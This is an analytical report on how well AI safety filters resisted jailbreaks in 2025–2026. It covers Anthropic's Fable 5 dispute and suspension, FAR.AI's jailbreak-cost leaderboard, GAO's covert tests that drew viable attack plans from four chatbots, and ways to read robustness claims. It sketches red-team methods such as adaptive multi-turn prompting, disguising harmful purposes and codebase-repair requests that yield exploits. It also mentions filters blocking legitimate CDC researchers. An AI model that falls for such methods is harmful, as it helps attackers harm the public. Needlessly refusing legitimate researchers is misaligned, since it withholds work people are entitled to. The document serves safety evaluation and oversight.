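Anthropic did not yet know that its bioweapon filters had not run at all on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the failure in August. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people used the platforms in that time, for some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have flagged dangerous exchanges for review.

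Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts, and the search flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people whose job was to attack its models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the filters, but they could not have found this gap because they used systems on which the filters were running. Nobody needed a jailbreak to get past the filters on the contractor platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone seeking to cause harm could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors.

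## The dispute over Claude Fable 5's safeguards, June and July 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 was limited to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. Both versions ran on the same trained network, but Fable 5 had extra filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead. By Friday evening the US government had restricted both versions because of a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic had switched them off for all customers.

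### What Anthropic said on 9 June

Anthropic had kept its first model of this class, Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It hoped to release models with such abilities generally once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". In Fable 5's launch post, Anthropic called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

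Anthropic's main evidence was its report that an outside bounty had produced "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It wrote that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". The company aimed to make any that remained so slow and costly to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely.

Testers spent nearly all of the 1,000 hours attacking a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the public part of the bounty, with about 100,000 attempts, used Opus 4.8 behind filters similar to Fable 5's. A private contest on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Entrants in both contests could not run highly automated attacks or rewind a conversation after a filter had blocked it. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* nevertheless reported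 that Anthropic had put Fable 5 through 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's 2025 announcement about its filters had been easy to misread in the same way.

The system card also illustrates the difference between static and adaptive tests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about hacking, using 30 published jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, testing the same launch version of the filters, took a few hours to develop its own jailbreak, which got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model.

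Other results suggested the filters made attacks much harder. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could restart or rewind whenever a filter stopped it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. The company Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 behind similar filters, but needed five days to adapt its method to the launch version.

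Anthropic wrote, "We do not expect that our classifiers are perfectly robust", but it thought they would last "several days of continuous attack" by leading specialists. Including a time made the forecast easier to check than a claim of robustness, but Anthropic did not say what would count as failure. If any jailbreak counted, the forecast was wrong on the day it appeared, because the British institute had needed only a few hours. Nobody had publicly refuted it by the end of June if only a universal jailbreak counted.

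### A claimed jailbreak and a denial

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker well known for jailbreaks, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots and claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that people can often get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, but that separate filters keep running when this happens. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

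Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed, but the public evidence was too limited to settle whether it had been. Screenshots do not reliably show whether an answer would help an expert, and only Anthropic could search its records of how people had used the model. Anthropic's launch post had defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use a model as if it had no safeguards. Pliny's examples did not establish that anyone had found a universal jailbreak, though some might have been narrow jailbreaks.

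### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

A different finding led to the model's withdrawal. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. Amazon would not discuss its contacts with the government, and accounts differ on whether officials had asked the company to test the model.

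Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The model identified a number of vulnerabilities this way, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls on Friday between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relays Politico's account that officials were "unmoved" and felt that Amazon's findings proved there was a national security problem.

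The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

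The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of a security threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he had refused. Other officials told Politico they had pleaded with the company for hours and used export controls as a last resort.

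### Why officials would not accept a small bypass

Anthropic's own documents supported much of the officials' case. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". In one test reported in the system card, the version without filters produced a working exploit for flaws in Firefox's code in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was the same network, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

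A successful bypass also shows only the minimum that a technique can unlock. Amazon's researchers had used flaws that were already known or planted for the test, but an attacker could try the same technique on code with undiscovered flaws. Officials who first heard of the technique on Thursday had no quick way to learn what else it could unlock, and fixing a filter the following week would not undo the theft of a database or damage to a power grid.

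An answer meant for defense can still do harm. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and whoever receives the fix learns where the flaw is. Anthropic later acknowledged that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published fix.

Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities even after Anthropic argued that people could get the same results from other models. An unnamed official said Fable 5 should be treated differently because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. If the same technique could also unlock Fable 5's stronger abilities, a weaker model's success on easy flaws would do little to show that the bypass was harmless.

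The order fitted this argument poorly because it sorted users by nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. It also covered Mythos 5, whose cybersecurity filters Anthropic had deliberately removed for vetted defenders, so a bypass of Fable 5's filters gave no new reason to worry about those users. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

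Senator Mark Warner accepted that some AI models might need export restrictions, but he told CyberScoop that such decisions required clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had influenced this decision. The company was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, but Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected.

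### The same flaws from weaker models

Anthropic replied that a jailbreak matters only if it gives an attacker something new. In a statement on 12 June, it described the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. After more testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

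Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had asked only for the sort of help defenders need every day, and had then needed several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. She had seen a similar problem with the export controls on "intrusion software" agreed internationally in 2013. Those were worded so broadly that they also covered people reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

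On 14 June a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which opposed the order. Its signers included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking them away would hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter asked the government to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks.

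The signers were serious people, but most of them knew the Amazon report only secondhand. Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it and that her fellow signers had not. Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, had chosen her as a reviewer.

The comparison with weaker models is persuasive about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it doesn't answer the officials' worry about harder code. If all the flaws in a test are easy to find, strong and weak models will get similar results, and the test won't show whether the filters would have let the strong one do more. Neither Moussouris's review nor Anthropic's account of its tests mentions trying the same approach on flaws that only Mythos could find, an experiment that would have addressed the disagreement directly.

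Anthropic's description of the report also changed a little. On 12 June the company mentioned only minor findings. On 30 June it disclosed the exploit demonstration, but still called the behaviour routine defensive work. After Fable 5's return, however, Anthropic published a detailed list of permitted and blocked uses, which puts developing exploits in a high-risk group that the filters should block. By that list, the filters had arguably missed something they were meant to stop, even if many other models could have supplied it.

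### The demand for guardrails that nobody can get round

WIRED reported that officials demanded guardrails that cannot be circumvented. Sacks described a narrower request, to fix one known flaw. A company can fix a known flaw and check the fix, but testing cannot show that no other way around the guardrails exists.

Anthropic had already written that it suspected "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". It said that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, leading AI companies could not release new models at all. Moussouris made a similar point about fairness, saying that rival American models had weaker guardrails and would soon have nearly the same abilities, and that export controls could not reach foreign models that anyone can download.

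The history of published defences supports the experts' view that the demand was unachievable, but it gives less support to the idea that governments must therefore tolerate any narrow jailbreak. If no safeguard is perfect, a government may reasonably decide that some abilities are too dangerous to offer to the public behind an imperfect one. It would then need to say which abilities, how it measures them and how much remaining risk it will accept. Officials told Axios that future models above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. They had thus begun to name a threshold, but had not published a way to tell when a model crossed it.

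### The return on 1 July

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, with a new filter trained to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

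Anthropic said that the new filter blocked the "specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. This figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks, or whether the filter would stop somebody who studied it and changed their approach. Oracle's patch against requests containing a space would also have scored well on a test that used only Litchfield's example.

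Even for the one technique, readers would need to know how many attempts Anthropic made and how much they differed. A rate per attempt also understates an attacker's chance of succeeding over many tries, although Anthropic might notice and stop someone who kept triggering the filter. Anthropic said that what still got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The remaining risk from this technique is therefore probably small, but the percentage alone does not establish that.

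The new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the technique would burden defenders, but had been too pessimistic about whether anyone could block it. After the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that kept good tools from the people who needed them.

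### The safety margin

Anthropic explained the strictness of its filters with the idea of a safety margin. Requests range from plainly harmless, such as fixing a known bug, through ambiguous, such as looking for unknown flaws, to plainly harmful, such as writing ransomware. A filter set to start blocking exactly where harm begins would let some dangerous requests through by mistake. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this margin wider than ever before.

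The filter has a safety margin, so it also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The mildest jailbreaks only get one of these requests past the filter. More serious ones unlock one dangerous behaviour, and the worst are universal. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in the mildest group.

This is a sensible way to design a filter, since a small mistake is then unlikely to cause much harm. But it also gives the company a convenient answer after any break, which is that the attacker reached only the margin. Herley's advice to name the conditions in advance applies here. Anthropic's later list makes this easier by dividing cybersecurity work into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk uses that could serve attack or defence, low-risk uses of the same kind, and benign uses. Outsiders can compare the next reported jailbreak with these groups.

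One boundary on the list is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic allows Fable 5 to search for vulnerabilities in principle, but wants to block it from finding those that other widely available models cannot. The filter would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, which may be unclear until somebody has found it. The boundary will also move whenever a rival releases a better model.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

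After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to grade jailbreaks, so that companies and governments could agree on which ones needed an urgent response. Its draft scores each technique on four points:

- *Capability gain* is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
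- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the level of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Reviewers may raise the result, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

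The scores below for Amazon's technique are illustrative, not Anthropic's. The technique required no rare skill with language models, so it would score fairly high for ease, though its manual steps might lower the score a little. It would get full marks for discoverability because news reports had described it, and more than zero for breadth because it worked on several flaws. But according to Anthropic's evidence, weaker models could do everything the report demonstrated. If so, the capability gain is zero and the other three scores don't matter.

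If the same technique had led Fable 5 to serious flaws that no other model or tool could find, the capability gain might have been 4, the maximum. With high scores on the other points, the jailbreak would then have ranked near the top of the scale. Officials and Anthropic could therefore have agreed about nearly every fact in Amazon's report and still put the jailbreak at opposite ends of the scale, because they disagreed about the capability gain. Settling that disagreement with the scale would require a test on harder code.

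Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show that a jailbreak's score depends on when it occurs. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior today would add nothing and would rank as CJS-0.

Measuring a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But as more companies release models that are good at hacking, each new jailbreak will add less to those tools, so severity scores will fall even if the total danger from AI-assisted hacking has risen. A company with weak safeguards also lowers the scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models, because attackers can already use its model. A government worried about the overall level of risk would therefore need another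 measure.

### Looser filters in August and after

At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company chose a very broad filter so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier. Anthropic later rewrote the rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain an illness, but questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

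The 85% figure measures how much less the filter interrupted people. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and risky requests, but it gave no figures for how well that version resisted jailbreaks. The claim that Fable 5 had strong biology safeguards in June refers to a different filter from the one in use after 7 August, so a test of the June filter does not show that the later one is strong.

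Anthropic later loosened its rules on the issue behind the June dispute. It said in the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, that the model would be allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

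## What outside testers found in released models, 2025 and 2026

AI companies designed or paid for most of the tests behind the figures they publish. People who had no part in building the safeguards have also tested them, and some have compared models from several companies.

### From minutes to hours

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of the institute's testing. Its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but according to Computer Weekly, the time they needed to find them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

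The increase applied only to certain models and certain kinds of harmful request. The government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that protection still varied between companies.

The institute's several hours are far fewer than the 1,736 hours Anthropic's testers spent on its newest filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Both figures could be right, because they concern different systems and the institute's specialists are probably more skilled than the average bounty hunter. In June 2026 the institute again needed only a few hours to get a narrower jailbreak past the launch version of Claude Fable 5's filters.

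### The price of breaking four models

On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost at under $300 each for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

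The testers used the same paid access as any software developer. According to the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, they assembled 1,500 attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software selected 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500.

They tried these attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Each area had 72 requests. An attack counted as universal if it got detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than four of the eight.

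| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

FAR.AI described the conditions as identical, but they differed slightly. It tested Gemini two weeks before the others, and it first tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. Models are generally easier to jailbreak at lower settings, so this should have put those two models at a disadvantage, yet they did best.

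The prices depend on how they are calculated. The $58 and $278 figures are what the testers spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. FAR.AI also calculated what an attacker would pay to confirm that a jailbreak was reliable, after allowing for near-duplicates. By that measure, the price was $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, which left the ranking unchanged.

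The announcement also overstated one result. It said $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information out of Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the technical report counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one area and lists none for biology on any of the four models.

Even the biology result is uncertain, because FAR.AI used AI graders to decide which answers were harmful. When people checked a sample, they found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed the same share in the full test, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would get credit for only 48, fewer than the 54 needed to count as universal. The graders could still detect universal biology jailbreaks, since they counted ten on the older Grok 4.3, but they may have missed others.

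This problem casts less doubt on the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from the two companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful jailbreaks among them.

### What "held" means at a fixed budget

None of the 1,500 attacks worked universally against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 is a statistical estimate of what an attacker would have to spend. If 1,000 attacks chosen at random from a collection all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks in that collection work. An attacker choosing from it would then need more than 330 attempts on average to find one that works. FAR.AI multiplied that number by the cost of testing each attack.

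The estimate therefore depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks and all had failed, the minimum cost would have been about ten times higher, even though the models were no stronger. FAR.AI gave the same minimum for both models, so the figure can't be used to tell which is harder to break. The figure is also an average. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one within 100 attempts, for roughly $4,300.

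FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because running them on this scale would have cost too much, though it acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their absence helps explain why Fable 5 withstood the test in July after the British institute had got past its filters in June, although Anthropic had also added a filter in between. A static test gives much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Grok and Gemini failed against attacks that nobody had tailored to them, so a determined attacker would probably do even better.

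In the same tests, testers also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks found in its predecessor, but it had at least as many as before in the other four areas. FAR.AI attributed the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and pointed out that other companies could copy the methods, which are public.

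The testers did not check whether the instructions they obtained would work. They argued that checking would not change the ranking, because the gap between the models was so large.

### DeepSeek's refusals

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but that jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks.

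The testers estimated that the easiest of their three jailbreaks would take an attacker about 15 minutes and the hardest about two and a half hours. Someone had already shared the easiest one on social media for use on an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

A company that counted only refusals of direct requests could have advertised a perfect score for this model. DeepSeek can add protections to the service it runs, but it can't add them to copies people have already downloaded, just as film studios couldn't protect discs they had already sold.

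FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the harmful requests for its ranking.

### Covert tests by the US government

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested whether somebody with an ordinary account could get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok to help plan a terrorist attack. Investigators used two of the platforms to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that all four produced plans GAO judged viable, each in less than 12 hours.

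*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, says the investigators posed as people who knew little about AI and began with prompts prepared from published sources. These static prompts failed on all four platforms. The investigators then adapted their prompts to each answer and got past the safeguards. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result, but each platform's safeguards failed in less than half that time.

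GAO checked the plans by consulting a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, looking for the suggested materials in shops and visiting some of the proposed targets. It could not safely check every step. GAO called a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack succeeded. The plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls would have made the targets in another hard to see.

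GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but worried that AI could turn it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require comparing the investigators with people doing the same task using only a search engine.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the test once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. The results show that somebody without special access could get past the safeguards of all four, but they can't be used to rank the companies or estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

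Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and concluded that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policies. As with the hotel locksmith, the attack eventually worked despite a low success rate per attempt, and GAO obtained a plan it considered viable.

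### Why these results look worse than the ranking

In July 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that they obtained information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. Their success rate reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant.

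Two days after Constantin's article, FAR.AI published results that listed no universal biology jailbreak on any of its four models. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cisco's result, because FAR.AI was looking for a reusable technique that worked on at least three-quarters of its biology requests. Cisco's researchers could steer each conversation, so they didn't need a technique that would also work on the next question. How worrying the 88% is depends on what they counted as a success. "Information about biological weapons" could cover both a general account of how a disease spreads and instructions for making it spread faster.

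GAO's tests differed from the ranking in other ways too. They took place in the spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5. GAO's investigators adapted their questions as they went, whereas FAR.AI prepared every message in advance. GAO also needed only one viable plan from each platform.

Perhaps the most important difference is the kind of harm. For half of its requests, FAR.AI chose technical questions with almost no innocent use, rejecting any that would be harmless without the stated purpose. The other half stated a harmful purpose openly. An attack plan, however, can include many facts that are harmless separately, such as the date of a public event or the route to a hotel. A filter that blocked all such questions would make the chatbot useless for planning a holiday. Even a company whose filters reliably block weapons recipes will therefore find it hard to stop users who hide their purpose.

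Casual users may get different results. Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning* describes a test in which eight of ten chatbots would help plan violence, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI typically refused. Claude also refused GAO's investigators at first, but they kept trying.

Stricter filters could improve all these results, but they could also block more people with good reasons to ask. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

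### Who gets to test

GAO did not need the companies' permission to open accounts, but outsiders can test a model this way only after its release, and they cannot easily tell which safeguard stopped them. Governments can ask to see models earlier, though in Britain and the United States they have depended largely on the companies' cooperation.

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said in its launch post that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. The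 magazine that published Jones's article asked Anthropic for comment but printed no reply. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. The institute had tested OpenAI's new Astra model the week before.

This decision may have been partly a response to the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models that summer. Because of it, the institute lost the chance to find problems before Mythos 5.1 reached its first users.

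Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving US government scientists access to unreleased models. The White House has also been developing a voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, officials told companies that the scheme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Early testing matters most for these models because developers can't repair them after release.

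Even when outsiders get access, the public may not learn what they find. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in Virginia where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. NIST ran the programme but never published the results, reportedly for political reasons.

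## How to read a robustness statement in a system card

Without outside results, most people have to judge a safeguard by what its maker writes at launch. They need to know who the attacker is assumed to be, who tested the safeguard, how long they tried, and whether they adapted their attacks to it. They also need to know what counted as a successful attack and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked, but few statements cover all six points.

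### Anthropic on Claude Fable

Anthropic's launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that Fable 5.2 has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and that they are why the company can offer the model to everyone. The post names the subjects the safeguards cover, but "strong" is too vague for any test to refute.

In September Anthropic made a more precise statement in the system card for the previous version: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." This describes the result of a search and is limited to what Anthropic knew. "Critical" is the top level of the company's draft severity scale, so the statement would still be true if testers had found several jailbreaks one level below it. The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so the statement does not apply to biological weapons.

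How a jailbreak is found and reported can lower its grade. Under the draft rules, Anthropic gives a technique no points for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A jailbreak from a bounty hunter who has signed a confidentiality agreement therefore starts with a lower total than the same jailbreak posted on a public forum, though reviewers may raise that total. A reader may worry more about a well-funded group that could find the same technique and keep it secret.

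The card's summary compares overblocking across models but gives no rate. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did at launch, which was easy to achieve because Fable 5 had been unusually strict. It blocks more of them than Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5.1 had "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". By September that phrase could describe either the June filter or the looser August one.

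The results also depend on which version was tested and what instructions it was given. The same card covers Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, and reports that it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Adding the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website improved the results. A business that builds a product on the model with different instructions can't assume it will get the better results.

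### OpenAI on GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" when it released the model in September. It based this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

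That is a large improvement on one set of tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 41% of them, was one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break with 1,500 attacks in July. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, and it attacked the whole product, including the filters around the model. OpenAI attributed its 8.5% figure to training the model itself to refuse. If the test left out the filters, that figure overstates how often an ordinary user could get past the safeguards, and readers can't compare it with a figure for a whole product.

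OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follows good practice by reporting static jailbreak tests separately from tests that run over several turns of conversation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October card for two cheaper models, goes further. It gives results at several attack budgets, and both models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every one, according to Bao Yilong's Chinese-language article for the news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI: GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks*. Results at several budgets show how quickly a defence weakens as the budget grows, which a single percentage cannot show.

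GPT-6 Sol also scored 97.13% on a test of injections planted in material it reads. At that rate, an agent that met 1,000 such injections would follow about 29. Bao adds that OpenAI trained the models to resist GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. If the test attacks came from the same source as the training attacks, an attacker with a different method might succeed more often, as happened with the image detectors of 2017.

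OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, quotes its main points in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI rated both new models "Critical" for hacking ability and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. It disclosed that it had adjusted what the models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Mowshowitz praised the company for reporting the regressions plainly and considered the problem partly fixed.

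Both statements can be true if the filters around the model improved while the model's own resistance got worse. A model that refuses a wider range of requests will do better on a jailbreak test even if it is just as easy to fool, because more of the attacker's requests are now forbidden. To tell whether the adjustment made the model harder to fool or only stricter, readers need to know how often it refused harmless requests before and after.

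SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a short summary of an outside test can include. It gives the date the biosecurity group got access (26 October), the date of its final report (13 November) and the versions it tested, including one with no biology filters around it and one with no biology safeguards at all. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused all of them.

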